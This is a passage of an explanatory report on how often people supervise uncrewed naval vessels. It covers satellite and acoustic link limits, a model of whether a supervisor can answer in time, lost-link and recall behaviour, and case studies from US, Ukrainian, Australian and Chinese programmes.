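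An enemy can jam the terminal on the vessel, which affects one area, or the satellite's own receiver, which can cut off everyone who shares it. Military Times' *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the Starlink constellation at close to 10,000 satellites, too many for an enemy to disable easily. A navy that rents its link also has to plan for the owner's decisions. The article cites an earlier Reuters report that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, unexpectedly switched off access for Ukrainian troops who were trying to retake territory.

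According to Li, Chitre and Stojanovic (2025), in *Underwater acoustic communications*, radio waves at about 10 kilohertz travel only a few metres under water, and blue-green light no more than about 100 metres. Sound can travel tens or even hundreds of kilometres, but it moves at only 1,500 metres per second and carries a few kilobits per second over 10 kilometres. Over tens of kilometres, the typical rate drops to a few hundred bits per second, according to Hydro International's *Underwater Communications and the Level of Autonomy of AUVs*. For distances up to 1,500 metres, the manufacturer's specification in LinkQuest's *Underwater Acoustic Modems* gives 6,600 bits per second of useful data.

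| Link | Typical data rate (bits per second) | One-way delay | Common causes of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line-of-sight radio | Millions | Under 0.002 seconds | Horizon, terrain, nearby jamming |
| Geostationary satellite | Thousands to tens of millions | About 0.25 seconds | Jamming of the terminal or the satellite |
| Low-orbit satellite broadband | Tens to hundreds of millions | A few hundredths of a second | Congestion, network-wide outage, jamming |
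| Sound, 1.5 km | 6,600 | 1 second | Noise, echoes |
| Sound, 10 km | A few thousand | 6.7 seconds | Noise, echoes, shadow zones |
| Sound, 50 km | A few hundred | 33 seconds | Noise, echoes, shadow zones |

The radio and satellite rates are approximate because they vary widely with the equipment. The delays for sound cover only travel through the water, and the modems add more, according to *Compressed Underwater Acoustic Communications for Dynamic Interaction with Underwater Vehicles* (2019).

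Acoustic links also drop out without enemy interference. Waves and drifting change the paths sound takes as it echoes between the surface and the seabed, so the signal fades in and out. Differences in the speed of sound bend the signal away from some places, leaving shadow zones. Li and colleagues list cracking ice and snapping shrimp among the sources of noise. Because sonar can pick up an acoustic message, a vehicle that reports in may reveal its position.

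Relays can increase capacity. In an example from Li and colleagues, a 100-kilometre link has about 1 kilohertz of usable bandwidth as a single hop and about 10 kilohertz when split into ten 10-kilometre hops. The sound still takes 67 seconds to travel the whole distance. A quicker option is to station an uncrewed surface vessel above the underwater vehicle to receive the sound and pass the message on by satellite. Ocean News' *HII Odyssey ACS Software Bridges Manned & Unmanned Naval Fleets* describes software that the American shipbuilder HII offers for this. This relay works only while the surface vessel stays close, and an enemy who finds it learns roughly where to look for the underwater vehicle.

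### Why piloting needs so much capacity

The patent application distinguishes remote control commands, such as "Turn Right", from supervisory commands, such as "Return to Ship". Both fit into a few bytes, but remote control needs far more link capacity because the pilot needs a fresh picture of the surroundings many times a second to know when to turn. Under supervision, the vehicle's computer processes the picture on board and only has to send its results over the link.

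An uncompressed colour image of 1,280 by 720 pixels contains about 22 million bits, so video at 30 images a second requires 664 million bits per second. Compression can reduce that to around 2 million bits per second, mostly by leaving out whatever hasn't changed since the previous image. A status report with the ship's position, course, speed, fuel and faults fits into about 50 bytes, or 400 bits. Over an acoustic link of 300 bits per second, sending the report takes 1.3 seconds, while sending one second of compressed video takes almost two hours.

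A compressed 50-kilobyte photograph would take 22 minutes to send on that link. That delay may be acceptable if the supervisor only has to identify a slow vessel. But onboard software chooses which photograph to send, and the supervisor can't look around for anything it left out.

Compression also doesn't shorten the travel time. If a pilot steers an underwater vehicle from 10 kilometres away, each picture is at least 6.7 seconds old when it arrives, and the pilot's command takes another 6.7 seconds to reach the vehicle. At 4 knots, the vehicle moves 27 metres between taking the picture and receiving the command. Engineers have sent video through water, but Li and colleagues mention only short links and vertical ones in deep water, where echoes do less damage. Varagnolo, Campagnaro and Zorzi (2026) present software for piloting a small underwater robot over a low-rate acoustic link, so piloting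 without a fast connection may be possible, but they too describe bandwidth, delay and the changeable channel as significant constraints.

### Who starts the exchange

With scheduled check-ins, the ship transmits at agreed times, and the supervisor replies while the channel is open. If the ship misses a check-in, the supervisor knows that something is wrong, but not whether the ship has sunk or its antenna has broken.

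Under reporting by exception, the ship contacts the supervisor only when something meets a threshold that people set beforehand. This saves link capacity and the supervisor's attention. But because silence is normal, a supervisor who hears nothing cannot tell whether the night is quiet, the ship is lost, or the software has failed to recognise a submarine. A short "still operating" message every hour or so confirms that the ship is not lost, but the supervisor still cannot tell whether the software has missed a submarine.

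The ship also starts the exchange when it requests permission. It might report a possible submarine and ask to follow it, allowing 15 minutes for a reply. The most important part of this scheme is what the ship does if no reply arrives in time. If the default is to refrain, a person is in the loop, but an enemy can stop the pursuit by jamming the link. If the default is to proceed, the person is at best on the loop, and jamming removes the veto. The ship's log would then record that nobody objected, whether the supervisor had considered the request or never received it.

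A ship that has to avoid detection may listen without transmitting. The supervisor can still change its plan, but gets no acknowledgement and learns nothing about events around the ship. Navies have long sent orders to submerged submarines this way, using very-low-frequency radio. The supervisor's orders can name events important enough to justify breaking silence, so that the ship reports by exception for those events alone.

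Designers can mix these schemes. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) describes a team of robots that entered a DARPA competition to search tunnels and caves. Two wheeled and two four-legged robots kept exploring when they lost contact, and shared their maps and finds when they came back into range. A single supervisor intervened five times in the hour-long final run, and the team finished third. The task suited the method because the robots were looking for things like backpacks, which, unlike a submarine, would still be there when a late report arrived.

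### How often an answer arrives in time

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how the time between contacts limits what a person can decide.

Suppose the supervisor and the ship make contact every *T* minutes, and something that needs a decision happens at a random moment. The wait until the next contact is equally likely to be anything from zero to *T*. The supervisor then needs *L* minutes to read the report, decide and get an answer to the ship. If the decision window is *w* minutes, the answer arrives in time when the wait is no longer than *w* − *L*. The probability of that is

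(*w* − *L*) / *T*, when *w* lies between *L* and *T* + *L*.

For a shorter window the probability is zero, and for a longer one it is 100 per cent.

If contact comes every 120 minutes, the response delay is 3 minutes and the decision window is 15 minutes, the probability that a supervisor can respond in time is (15 − 3)/120, or 10 per cent. Fifteen minutes is about as much warning as the merchant ship had in the pirate scenario described earlier. A ship at 25 knots covers 50 nautical miles between contacts, so it may be far from the site of the event by the time the supervisor learns of it.

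The next table keeps the response delay at 3 minutes and varies the rest.

| Event (decision window) | Contact every 2 hours | Contact every 6 hours | Alert channel always available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing boat turns across the bow (2 minutes) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pirates approach a merchant ship (15 minutes) | 10% | 3% | 100% |
| Suspicious vessel leaves the area (1 hour) | 48% | 16% | 100% |
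| Storm moves towards the patrol (4 hours) | 100% | 66% | 100% |

An alert channel lets the ship call as soon as it detects the event, which removes the wait. The answer then arrives in time whenever the window is at least as long as the response delay. In the pirate case, this raises the probability of a timely answer from 10 to 100 per cent. It makes no difference in the fishing boat case, which the ship's software has to handle under any of these arrangements.

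The table assumes that the alert always works. Let *q* be the probability that the ship recognises the event and gets its alert through. If the supervisor would otherwise notice the event at the next routine contact, the overall probability becomes

*q* + (1 − *q*)(*w* − *L*) / *T*.

In the pirate case this gives 91 per cent when *q* is 0.9 and 55 per cent when *q* is 0.5. An enemy who jams the link before attacking can reduce *q* to zero and block the routine contacts too. A navy that had measured *q* on days without jamming would then have badly overestimated its supervisors' chances during such an attack.

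The assumption of random timing is also optimistic. An enemy who knows the schedule can act just after a check-in, when the next one is nearly two hours away, and the 10 per cent figure then falls to zero. Irregular contact times would make it harder for the enemy to time an action this way.

Responding faster helps little when contact is sparse. In the pirate case, cutting the response delay from 3 minutes to 90 seconds raises the probability only from 10 to about 11 per cent, while halving the contact interval doubles it to 20 per cent. With a working alert channel, the outcome depends on the response delay and on how many other vehicles need the same person's attention, which a later section discusses.

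### What a vehicle does when the link fails

A vehicle usually detects a lost link with a timer that restarts with every message. A remotely piloted aircraft can treat a few seconds of silence as a failure, but a ship scheduled for contact every six hours can't, because it spends almost all its time without contact. If the ship's designers allow for one missed contact, twelve hours can pass after the last message before any lost-link behaviour begins.

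The vehicle may then continue its mission. Ocean News reports HII's claim that its software does this when satellite contact fails, while looking for another communications path. This is usually sensible for a survey, but the danger is that the vehicle's orders are out of date. If two governments settle a dispute at noon, a ship that lost its link at eleven may go on following the other side's submarine for days.

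An aircraft can loiter by circling and a ship by holding position, which keeps the vehicle where its owners can find it. But the aircraft burns fuel it may need to get home, and a stationary boat is an obstacle. In August 2025, David Jeans of Reuters described a US Navy test off California the month before, in which one drone boat stalled and another ran into its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. A software glitch caused the stall, not a lost radio link, but a boat that stops on purpose would face the same hazard from traffic that doesn't expect it.

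A vehicle that returns home when it loses its link gives up the mission, and an enemy who knows this rule can send a whole fleet home by jamming it. The vehicle's route home may also lead the enemy to the base. A US military briefing published by NDIA, a defence-industry association, lists "Unsafe UxS returns to base" as a hazard (UxS means unmanned system). The fault that broke the link may also have damaged the steering or weapons, and the people waiting at the pier have no data showing whether it did.

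Shutting down is safest for a vehicle that can sink or settle on the seabed without harming anyone. An aircraft that shuts down in flight will crash. A surface ship that shuts down drifts unlit in the path of other vessels, and an enemy can tow it away with its sensors and software aboard.

The last option is to change the vehicle's permissions, whatever it does about its route. Designers can narrow them, for example by forbidding pursuit or the use of weapons until contact returns, which allows an enemy to disarm the vehicle by jamming it. They can also widen them, as in some of the goal-reasoning agents described earlier, and jamming then gives the machine more freedom. (A later section covers US policy on weapons after a loss of communications.)

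Designers can also arrange these behaviours in a sequence. An aircraft might continue for ten minutes, climb to try to regain the signal, circle for half an hour and then fly home. Someone has to choose each step and time limit before departure, so that person's judgement replaces the supervisor's while the link is down.

### Why a recall order may not work

A recall order needs a working link to reach the vehicle, though officials often cite the ability to recall a vehicle as evidence of human control. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) uses the term "command entity" for a human in authority who can authorise a person or software to control a vehicle, and who can rescind or transfer that authorisation. If the link fails, the commander still has this authority but cannot exercise it.

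A link that drops some messages can also leave the supervisor unsure whether an order arrived. If the supervisor sends a recall and hears nothing back, the ship may not have received it, or it may have turned for home and its acknowledgement was lost. Further acknowledgements reduce the doubt but cannot remove it, because the last message in any exchange can always be lost. The ship also has to verify that the recall is genuine, since an enemy could send a fake one.

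Giving a ship permission that expires can stop it even when a recall order can't reach it. Suppose the ship may follow a submarine for only four hours after its supervisor last renewed permission, and contact is due every two hours. The pursuit continues after one missed contact, but a longer failure ends it without a recall order. The ship could still travel 100 nautical miles at 25 knots before its permission ran out. An enemy could also end the pursuit by jamming the link for four hours, so the navy has to decide whether losing the submarine would be worse than being unable to recall the ship.

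### Link failures in trials and operations

The best-documented failures come from US Navy tests of drone boats off California. A Reuters investigation carried by Military Times, based on internal Navy documents and a person familiar with the matter, reported that a global Starlink outage in August 2025 cut off two dozen uncrewed vessels. They bobbed in the water while operations stopped for almost an hour. Reuters calls the network a "single point of failure", but does not say whether the boats stopped because they were programmed to or because they couldn't proceed without a person, which would imply very different things about their autonomy.

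Futurism's *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing* reports the outage alongside Starlink's claim of more than 99.9 per cent average uptime. That claim allows for up to almost nine hours of downtime a year, so an hour-long outage is compatible with it. But average uptime doesn't show whether the boats lose their links at the same time. If each boat had an independent link, the chance of losing all 24 at once would be negligible. Because they share a network, one fault can cut off the whole fleet, and its supervisors then have to deal with all 24 boats at once.

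The Navy also ran into capacity limits in April 2025, during tests with several boats and flying drones. Controlling them all used so much data that Starlink had trouble maintaining a solid connection. A Navy safety report concluded that relying on Starlink "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load", and also faulted radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat. If 24 boats each sent 2 megabits of video per second, they would need 48 megabits per second in total, but if each sent only a 400-bit report every ten seconds, they would need 960 bits per second, which even a modest satellite channel could carry. The April overload is therefore partly evidence of how much piloting or close monitoring the boats still needed.

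Long-distance control can also work well. *Naval Engineers Control Unmanned Vessels Across Countries from Mission Operation Center* (Holloway, 2025) reports that in the same month, US 6th Fleet staff in Naples controlled uncrewed systems off Portugal, some 2,000 kilometres away. That account comes from the Navy organisation that built the control system, and it gives no figures for how often the link dropped out. As far as the published accounts show, none of these trials included an enemy trying to break the link. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Reuters that the benefits of Starlink's wide coverage justify accepting its vulnerabilities. That view is reasonable if the boat can manage alone for an hour, but riskier otherwise.

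Some communication failures happen inside the vehicle. Jeans attributes two accidents to a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. One was the collision off California. In the other, which happened earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat. A supervisor with a perfect satellite connection can still lose control if the computer that receives the order cannot pass it to the one that runs the engine.

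The cause can be much harder to establish after a real loss. On 9 April 2026, a US Navy MQ-4C Triton, a large surveillance drone, disappeared from flight-tracking websites over the Persian Gulf. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Confirms MQ-4C Triton Crash* (2026), it had broadcast 7400, the code for a lost link to its pilot, and reportedly then switched to 7700, the code for a general emergency. It descended from 52,000 to 9,500 feet in just under 15 minutes before the signal ended. TWZ's *Navy MQ-4C Triton's Fate Unknown After Disappearing From Flight Tracking* (2026) treats the lost-link code as unconfirmed, and its *Navy MQ-4C Triton Surveillance Drone Crash In The Middle East Finally Confirmed* (2026) describes the circumstances of the crash as unknown. Even if the aircraft sent the code, an earlier fault on board, such as failing electrical power, may have caused the link to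 fail.

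## How are military vessels supervised in practice?

Navies more readily publish how far their uncrewed vessels sail than how often a person gives them orders. The table lists the main cases, with "undisclosed" where public accounts don't include the information.

| Vessel | Who supervises, and from where | How often | What the vessel decides | Armed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four US prototypes in the Pacific, 2023–24 | Sailors in Port Hueneme, California, or on a Navy ship in the region | Undisclosed | Course, speed, collision avoidance | Payloads undisclosed |
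| US medium-vessel sea trials, 2026 | Staff at a command and control station | One input in about 26 hours; monitoring undisclosed | Course, speed, collision avoidance | No weapons reported |
| Seahawk with a carrier group, 2026 | The carrier group; exact post undisclosed | Undisclosed | Course, speed, collision avoidance, routes around forbidden areas | Undisclosed; unarmed in 2021 |
| Ukraine's attack boats | A pilot at a distant site | Continuously during an attack | Little, though some can reportedly follow a set route | Yes |
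| Orca (US, undersea) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Navigation; the rest undisclosed | Intended to lay mines |
| Ghost Shark (Australia, undersea) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Navigation; the rest undisclosed | Strike role announced, weapons undisclosed |
| Large Chinese vessels | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Some displayed with weapons |

### Sea Hunter and the Overlord ships

Sea Hunter's early trials had people aboard as a precaution. In January 2019 Leidos, which built the ship, announced that Sea Hunter had sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back with nobody aboard for almost the whole voyage. Staff from an escort vessel boarded briefly to check the electrical and propulsion systems. The voyage is good evidence that the software could navigate in open ocean. But an escort also provides extra observers and a repair team, which a ship trailing a submarine on its own would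 lack.

The Navy's other early prototypes came from Overlord, a programme of the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office. The first two were commercial supply ships that contractors converted to steer themselves, and they still had bridges and cabins. When one sailed to the US West Coast in 2020, it had a crew aboard, but sailors from Surface Development Squadron One commanded the mission remotely, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. The crew rarely steered, but did steer through the Panama Canal.

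In an exercise that December, the ship ran autonomously for more than 130 hours, about 98 per cent of its time under way, and covered roughly 950 nautical miles. The percentage is a poor measure of how much the ship needed its crew, because the remaining time, a little under three hours, may have included the hardest moments. For example, a ship that cannot enter a harbour autonomously could still run autonomously for 99 per cent of an ocean crossing.

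The longest test of these prototypes ran from August 2023 to January 2024. Sea Hunter, its sister ship Seahawk and two Overlord ships, Ranger and Mariner, travelled a combined 46,651 nautical miles and visited ports in Japan and Australia. Commander Jeremiah Daley, who led the division that ran them, is quoted in Navy Times' *US Navy's four unmanned ships return from Pacific deployment* (2024) as saying they spent up to 50 days at a time at sea "almost exclusively" in autonomous mode. The Navy's own account, U.S. 3rd Fleet's *Integrated Battle Problem 23.2 Concludes as Unmanned Surface Vessels Return to Homeport* (2024), uses the weaker phrase "navigated primarily by autonomous systems". DefenseScoop's *Cadre of advanced Navy robo ships transit the Pacific* (2023) describes the ships as moving "largely on their own".

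These phrases are hard to convert into a number of takeovers. If "almost exclusively" meant 98 per cent of the time, people would still have steered a ship for 24 hours of a 50-day voyage. The ships also seem to have carried people for part of the deployment, since DefenseScoop reported that Daley returned with a small crew and the larger vessels.

Staff controlled the four ships either from an operations centre in Port Hueneme, California, or from another Navy ship in the region. They varied the number of operators and the number of vessels per console, and practised transferring control between locations. This became one of the most mature parts of the concept. Connecting the vessels and their payloads to the Navy's wider network of sensors and weapons needed more work, and Daley declined to identify the payloads.

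"Autonomous mode" describes who steers the ship, not how closely people watch it. Three sailors could have watched its cameras all night, or nobody could have looked for six hours. The deployment demonstrates long-distance navigation with little manual steering, but the Navy hasn't published the contact intervals, so the amount of human supervision is unknown.

At least one of these ships has fired a weapon. Ranger launched an SM-6 missile from a modular launcher in 2021, according to a Leidos press release published by Seapower Magazine as *Leidos autonomy earns its place at RIMPAC and with carrier strike group* (2026). The launch shows that this crewless type of ship can carry and fire a large missile, but it isn't evidence that the ship chose the target. Leidos credits its software with navigation and mission execution, but not with the decision to fire.

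### Taking the crew off completely

A supervisor 3,000 miles away can change a ship's course but cannot replace a blocked fuel filter. An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026) suggested that the largest planned ships would be better described as "optionally or lightly manned", because they might sometimes carry a few people while the Navy worked out the technology. Congress worried about whether their engines would survive an ocean crossing and made endurance tests a condition of further development. NAVSEA, the command that buys and maintains Navy ships, reports four successful tests in which different engine plants each ran for 720 hours (30 days) with no human intervention or maintenance allowed.

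DARPA's Defiant is a 180-foot ship that Serco designed and built without accommodation for people, under a programme called No Manning Required Ship. Greg Avicola, who managed the programme, told The Washington Times (2025) that the ship was only as wide as its largest piece of hardware required, since "we have no passengers to worry about". Davidson (2026) reports in *Commander of Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 12 concludes early command tour* that a Navy unit that had operated Sea Hunter and Ranger supported Defiant's sea trials.

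Because Defiant has no cabins, it carries no sailors who could take the wheel if its software failed, as they could on an Overlord ship. Instead, a person has to take over by radio or board from another vessel. If the radio link fails too, boarding is the only option. The published accounts of Defiant describe its construction and its ability to survive at sea in far more detail than its supervision.

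### The 2026 medium-vessel competition

The Navy planned two classes of large uncrewed ship, merged them into one programme in 2025, and cancelled that programme in March 2026. It replaced the programme with a marketplace, in which companies bring finished designs, test them at sea and qualify for production if they pass. Rebecca Gassler and Rear Admiral Derek Trinque told a Senate subcommittee in April that industry's technology was mature enough to skip further government-funded prototypes (Gassler and Trinque, 2026, *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*). Gassler ran the Navy's purchases of robotic systems at the time, and Trinque sets the requirements for its surface ships.

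On 29 May the U.S. Navy (2026) named seven firms whose vessels would go to sea trials: Sea Machines, Leidos, Saronic Technologies, Galliano Marine Services, PacMar Technologies, Birdon and Huntington Ingalls Industries (HII). Each firm that succeeded would receive $15 million and become eligible for production contracts. Four months later the Navy announced that it had chosen Galliano, HII and Saronic. It is buying ten vessels from each, at an average of $40 million per vessel, and expects the first before the end of September 2027, according to Military Times' *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (2026).

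The trials tested whether each vessel could perceive its surroundings, navigate under the collision regulations and complete a long mission, according to ExecutiveGov's *Navy Awards $1.2B in MUSV Production Agreements to 3 Firms*. For the long mission, each vessel had to run for roughly 26 hours and more than 360 nautical miles on a single input from a command and control station. The Vanguard USA's *Navy to buy 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels for $1.2B*, which draws on USNI News, attributes these figures to Chris Miller, the acting head of the Navy's robotics portfolio.

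This is the clearest public figure for how seldom a person instructed a US naval vessel, but it is easy to overstate. The Navy wants vessels that can travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots, which takes 100 hours. The trial lasted about a quarter of that time and required an average of only about 14 knots. Staff may also have watched the vessel's position and cameras throughout, ready to stop it, and still met the requirement if they sent no orders after the single input. The trial showed that a vessel can go a day without new instructions, but it didn't show that a vessel can safely go unwatched for that long.

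Accounts of Birdon's result conflict. Military Times says all seven firms completed the trials, while The Vanguard USA, citing USNI News, says Birdon took part but did not meet the requirements. The payments support the second account, because Leidos, PacMar and Sea Machines each received $15 million despite not winning a production contract, and Birdon got no such payment. Six of the seven designs therefore probably passed. The Navy hasn't published how close the vessels came to other ships or how many manoeuvres they got wrong, so the high pass rate could reflect either good software or an easy test.

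The trials have not shown how the vessels would behave against an enemy. Josh Richards, in The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026), argues that a long voyage demonstrates an engineering capability, but that commanders will learn how to use such a vessel with degraded communications only by repeatedly placing it alongside the fleet. HII's ten vessels will use its Odyssey software, which the company says continues the mission after losing satellite contact. Testing that claim independently under jamming would be more informative than another long voyage in good conditions.

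According to the trade site Uncrowned Armory's *US Navy picks 7 firms for MUSV prototypes ahead of 2027 fielding*, the solicitation requires the vessel to be able to stop all radio transmissions on command and carry on autonomously. This would deliberately make supervision sparser, because the vessel also has to report its health and status to a control station elsewhere and can't do so while silent.

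Gassler and Trinque also told the senators that the Navy was exploring contractor-operated vessels, owned by either the contractor or the government. The supervisor of a naval vessel could then be a company employee, which would greatly affect the vessel's legal status, as explained below. The testimony doesn't cover which missions contractors would operate vessels for, or who would give the employee orders.

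The next round of the competition drops the requirements for high speed and for refuelling at sea. Miller told reporters he wanted to relax some of the harder requirements to keep more companies competing. Testing could begin in mid-November 2026, and the Navy intends to consider proposals on a rolling basis for five years. The fleet will therefore probably include vessels that run quite different software and respond differently when a link fails, and the same small group of supervisors would have to learn those differences.

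### Seahawk and the Theodore Roosevelt

In January 2026, a Navy officer announced plans to deploy two medium-sized uncrewed vessels that year, one with a carrier strike group, according to Breaking Defense's *No longer ‘experimental’* (2026). Seahawk, a 145-ton trimaran 42 metres long, deployed with the USS Theodore Roosevelt group. It was the first time a carrier group had deployed with an uncrewed vessel too large to stow aboard another ship.

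Sources differ on when the carrier left San Diego. The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* gives 8 October. *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, gives late September and the Middle East as the destination. Leidos had already announced on 8 September that Seahawk was operating with the group. The announcement probably refers to exercises before departure, since the Navy released pictures that month of the destroyer USS Chafee practising refuelling with Seahawk.

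It is also unclear who controls Seahawk. Leidos says it works within the strike group's communications and command arrangements, which suggests that its supervisors are aboard one of the crewed ships. Bloomberg, citing Leidos, reports that the Roosevelt's personnel operated Seahawk at RIMPAC, a large naval exercise near Hawaii. But Leidos's release names Sea Hunter as the only medium uncrewed vessel there, so Bloomberg may have confused the two ships. Leidos says Sea Hunter then travelled more than 2,000 nautical miles autonomously from Pearl Harbor to San Diego.

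Most of what is public about Seahawk's abilities comes from the same release. According to Leidos, the vessel follows the collision regulations, avoids areas its operators have closed to it, switches to another communications path if one fails, and can follow waypoints without GPS. Operators can also control it remotely. Leidos reports more than 200,000 nautical miles and 14,000 hours of autonomous operation across all its vessels and software, and calls the hours safe. It doesn't define "safe" or list human interventions, so these totals are a better measure of experience than of reliability.

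Seahawk was unarmed when the Navy received it in 2021, and was equipped mainly for surveillance and tracking submarines. The Navy hasn't released its present configuration. Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, called it "a force multiplier" in October and added, "Imagine having more guns out there." This is weak evidence that Seahawk is armed, because Cao may have meant that it carries weapons now, that similar vessels will, or only that the group has become stronger.

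Gassler and Trinque testified that medium vessels will carry standard shipping containers, which may hold sensors, communications relays, supplies or weapons. The same vessel could therefore be unarmed on one voyage and armed on the next, with no visible change to its software or supervisors. They also promised that crewed ships "will assure command and control" of uncrewed systems under the most challenging combat conditions. In the transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, *To Receive Testimony on Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2026), Trinque adds that the Navy can use "local autonomy" without sacrificing the accountability of command at sea.

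That promise is easiest to keep when the crewed ship is close to the uncrewed one. If the crewed ship's antenna is 30 metres above the water and the other vessel's is 10, they can communicate directly at up to about 19 nautical miles, and within that range Seahawk would hardly be under sparse supervision.

But the testimony also compares the uncrewed vessels to the scouting ships that the Navy once sent ahead of its main fleet. A scout 100 miles ahead is beyond the horizon, so its supervisors need a satellite or an aircraft to relay their orders, and an enemy has a strong reason to attack that relay. Command is therefore much harder to assure for distant scouts than for vessels kept nearby. If a scout carries missiles, jamming prevents it from using them unless it can fire without an order, in which case the crewed ship lacks the control that the testimony implies.

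### Ukraine's attack boats

The uncrewed boats that Ukraine has used to sink or damage a number of Russian warships since 2022 are mainly piloted remotely, though people often cite them as proof that autonomous vessels work. Senator Rick Scott mentioned Ukraine at the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing when he urged the Navy to move faster.

Ukraine's military intelligence service uses the Magura V5, an uncrewed boat about 5.5 metres long that carries up to about 300 kilograms of explosives. A pilot steers it from a distant site using live video sent by satellite. In the attack that sank the Russian missile boat Ivanovets in early 2024, several boats approached in turn, and the video Ukraine released shows pilots aiming for holes that earlier boats had made. Some boats can reportedly follow a programmed route for the long approach before the pilot takes over near the target.

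Continuous piloting suits this task because the final run lasts minutes, the target is shooting and turning, and the boat doesn't have to return. Assigning one pilot to each boat is practical for a mission of a day or less, but would not be for a 50-day patrol. The method also keeps a person choosing the target until shortly before impact. Its weakness is that it depends on a communications link, and Ukraine lost the use of Starlink at least once during the war, as described earlier.

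Ukraine has since put guns and anti-aircraft missiles on some boats. In May 2025, its military intelligence service claimed that a Magura boat had shot down a Russian fighter with a missile. The missile homes in on its target after launch, but by Ukraine's account a person still controlled the boat. The war is therefore good evidence that small, cheap, armed boats can threaten a navy, but it doesn't do much to show whether an armed vessel can operate safely for long periods without human contact.

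### One operator, many small boats

The US Navy is trying to supervise small boats in groups. Defence Blog's *US Navy tests drone boat swarm* describes eight small prototypes that operated "with minimal human input" using a software package called Leviathan, which includes navigation, automatic target recognition and a common control system. The Navy says the package lets a single operator manage several vessels. The article doesn't give the number of operators in the test or how often they intervened, so the test doesn't establish that one person could manage all eight boats.

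Engineers at NIWC Atlantic, a US Navy information-warfare centre, tested a similar idea with the Portuguese Navy. One operator managed aircraft, surface craft and undersea vehicles from a distant centre. Eric Stephenson, the lead systems engineer, says the arrangement is a way to expand operations without more personnel. However, he is promoting it, and no enemy interfered with the trial. A later section covers how many vehicles one person can manage.

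The Navy set up three new drone divisions in San Diego in January 2026, according to the Miami Herald. The newspaper reports that most of the development work concerns 16-foot boats that cost less than $1 million each. Operators can send the boats commands by satellite from thousands of miles away. The Navy has also created an enlisted specialism for drone operators and a career path for officers.

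Small boats can also stay out alone. Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2026* (2026) describes a trial in which a T38 boat spent 192 hours at sea with nobody aboard and no escort. It travelled about 400 nautical miles into the Pacific, held its position for a long period and came back by itself. For two of the eight days it ran on one engine to save fuel. Because the T38 had no escort, this is stronger evidence of independence than Sea Hunter's 2019 voyage, though people may still have followed the T38's progress over a satellite link.

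The two accidents off California in 2025, described earlier, happened with people close by. According to David Jeans's Reuters report, a Saronic boat and a BlackSea Technologies boat collided in July. Some weeks before, a BlackSea boat had capsized its support boat, whose captain went into the water and was rescued.

Jeans attributes the accidents to both software and human error. After the second accident, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the outside autonomy software. The pause suggests that officials took the software problem seriously, but it was not a finding of fault. The public account does not specify the human error. Somebody may have sent a wrong command, misread a display or started a tow without isolating the engine.

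These possibilities call for different remedies. If two suppliers' programs gave conflicting information about whether a boat was under control, more attentive operators might not have helped. An operator may instead have sent a command to the wrong boat, a mistake that becomes more likely as each person supervises more boats. Saronic has since won one of the three contracts for medium vessels, which are far larger than the boats in the collision and would do far more damage if they hit something.

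### Orca, Ghost Shark and mine clearance

Orca is an uncrewed American submarine about the size of a subway car. The earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service report describes a plan to use it to secretly lay Hammerhead mines, which would be tethered to the seabed and each hold an anti-submarine torpedo. The Navy bought five prototypes in 2019 and added a sixth vehicle for testing and training, but contractor and supplier problems delayed them by years. No public account describes an operational Orca mission and includes how often the submarine communicated with its operators.

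Operating underwater would limit how closely Orca could be supervised, whatever the Navy decided. Boeing advertised a range of about 6,500 nautical miles for Echo Voyager, the vehicle from which it developed Orca, and covering that distance at 3 knots takes about 90 days. Far from any relay, Orca has to raise an antenna to use ordinary radio, and each time it does, an enemy could detect it.

Minelaying adds another delay between the human decision and its effect. A commander could choose the minefield in January, Orca could lay the mines in February, and a submarine could trigger one in June. The supervisor's most important decision therefore comes before Orca reaches the minefield. Once the mines are laid, recalling Orca would not affect them, and even a perfect communications link would help only if the mines could also receive orders.

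The company Anduril developed Ghost Shark with the Australian navy. In September 2025, the Australian government committed A$1.7 billion to a fleet of dozens for long-range surveillance and strike. Officials haven't disclosed which weapons Ghost Shark would carry or, more importantly for a vehicle meant to strike at long range, at what point a person would have to approve an attack.

Operators can supervise other undersea vehicles much more closely. Cao credited uncrewed vehicles with clearing mines from the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, and said this would have been impossible in a contested area without them. Mine clearance usually takes place in a known area over hours, and an operator can often review sonar images before deciding whether to destroy an object. The Navy hasn't described how it divided these decisions between operators and vehicles in Hormuz.

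### Chinese vessels

China has displayed large uncrewed vessels but revealed almost nothing about how people supervise them. At the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, a state-owned shipbuilder exhibited a trimaran about 58 metres long, which it presented as an uncrewed combat ship with missiles and a helicopter deck. In the September 2025 military parade in Beijing, trucks carried very large uncrewed submarines and uncrewed surface craft. The hardware therefore exists in some form, but the displays don't show whether it works, and the vehicles on the trucks may have been mock-ups.

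There is better evidence for Zhu Hai Yun, a ship with civilian status that China launched in 2022 for ocean research. It is designed to carry other drones. Its builders say that operators can control it remotely and that it can navigate by itself in open water. The technology would be useful to a navy, but it does not show how the Chinese navy would divide decisions between people and machines. Claims that Chinese vessels are more or less autonomous than American ones are therefore mostly guesses.

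### Who keeps the look-out?

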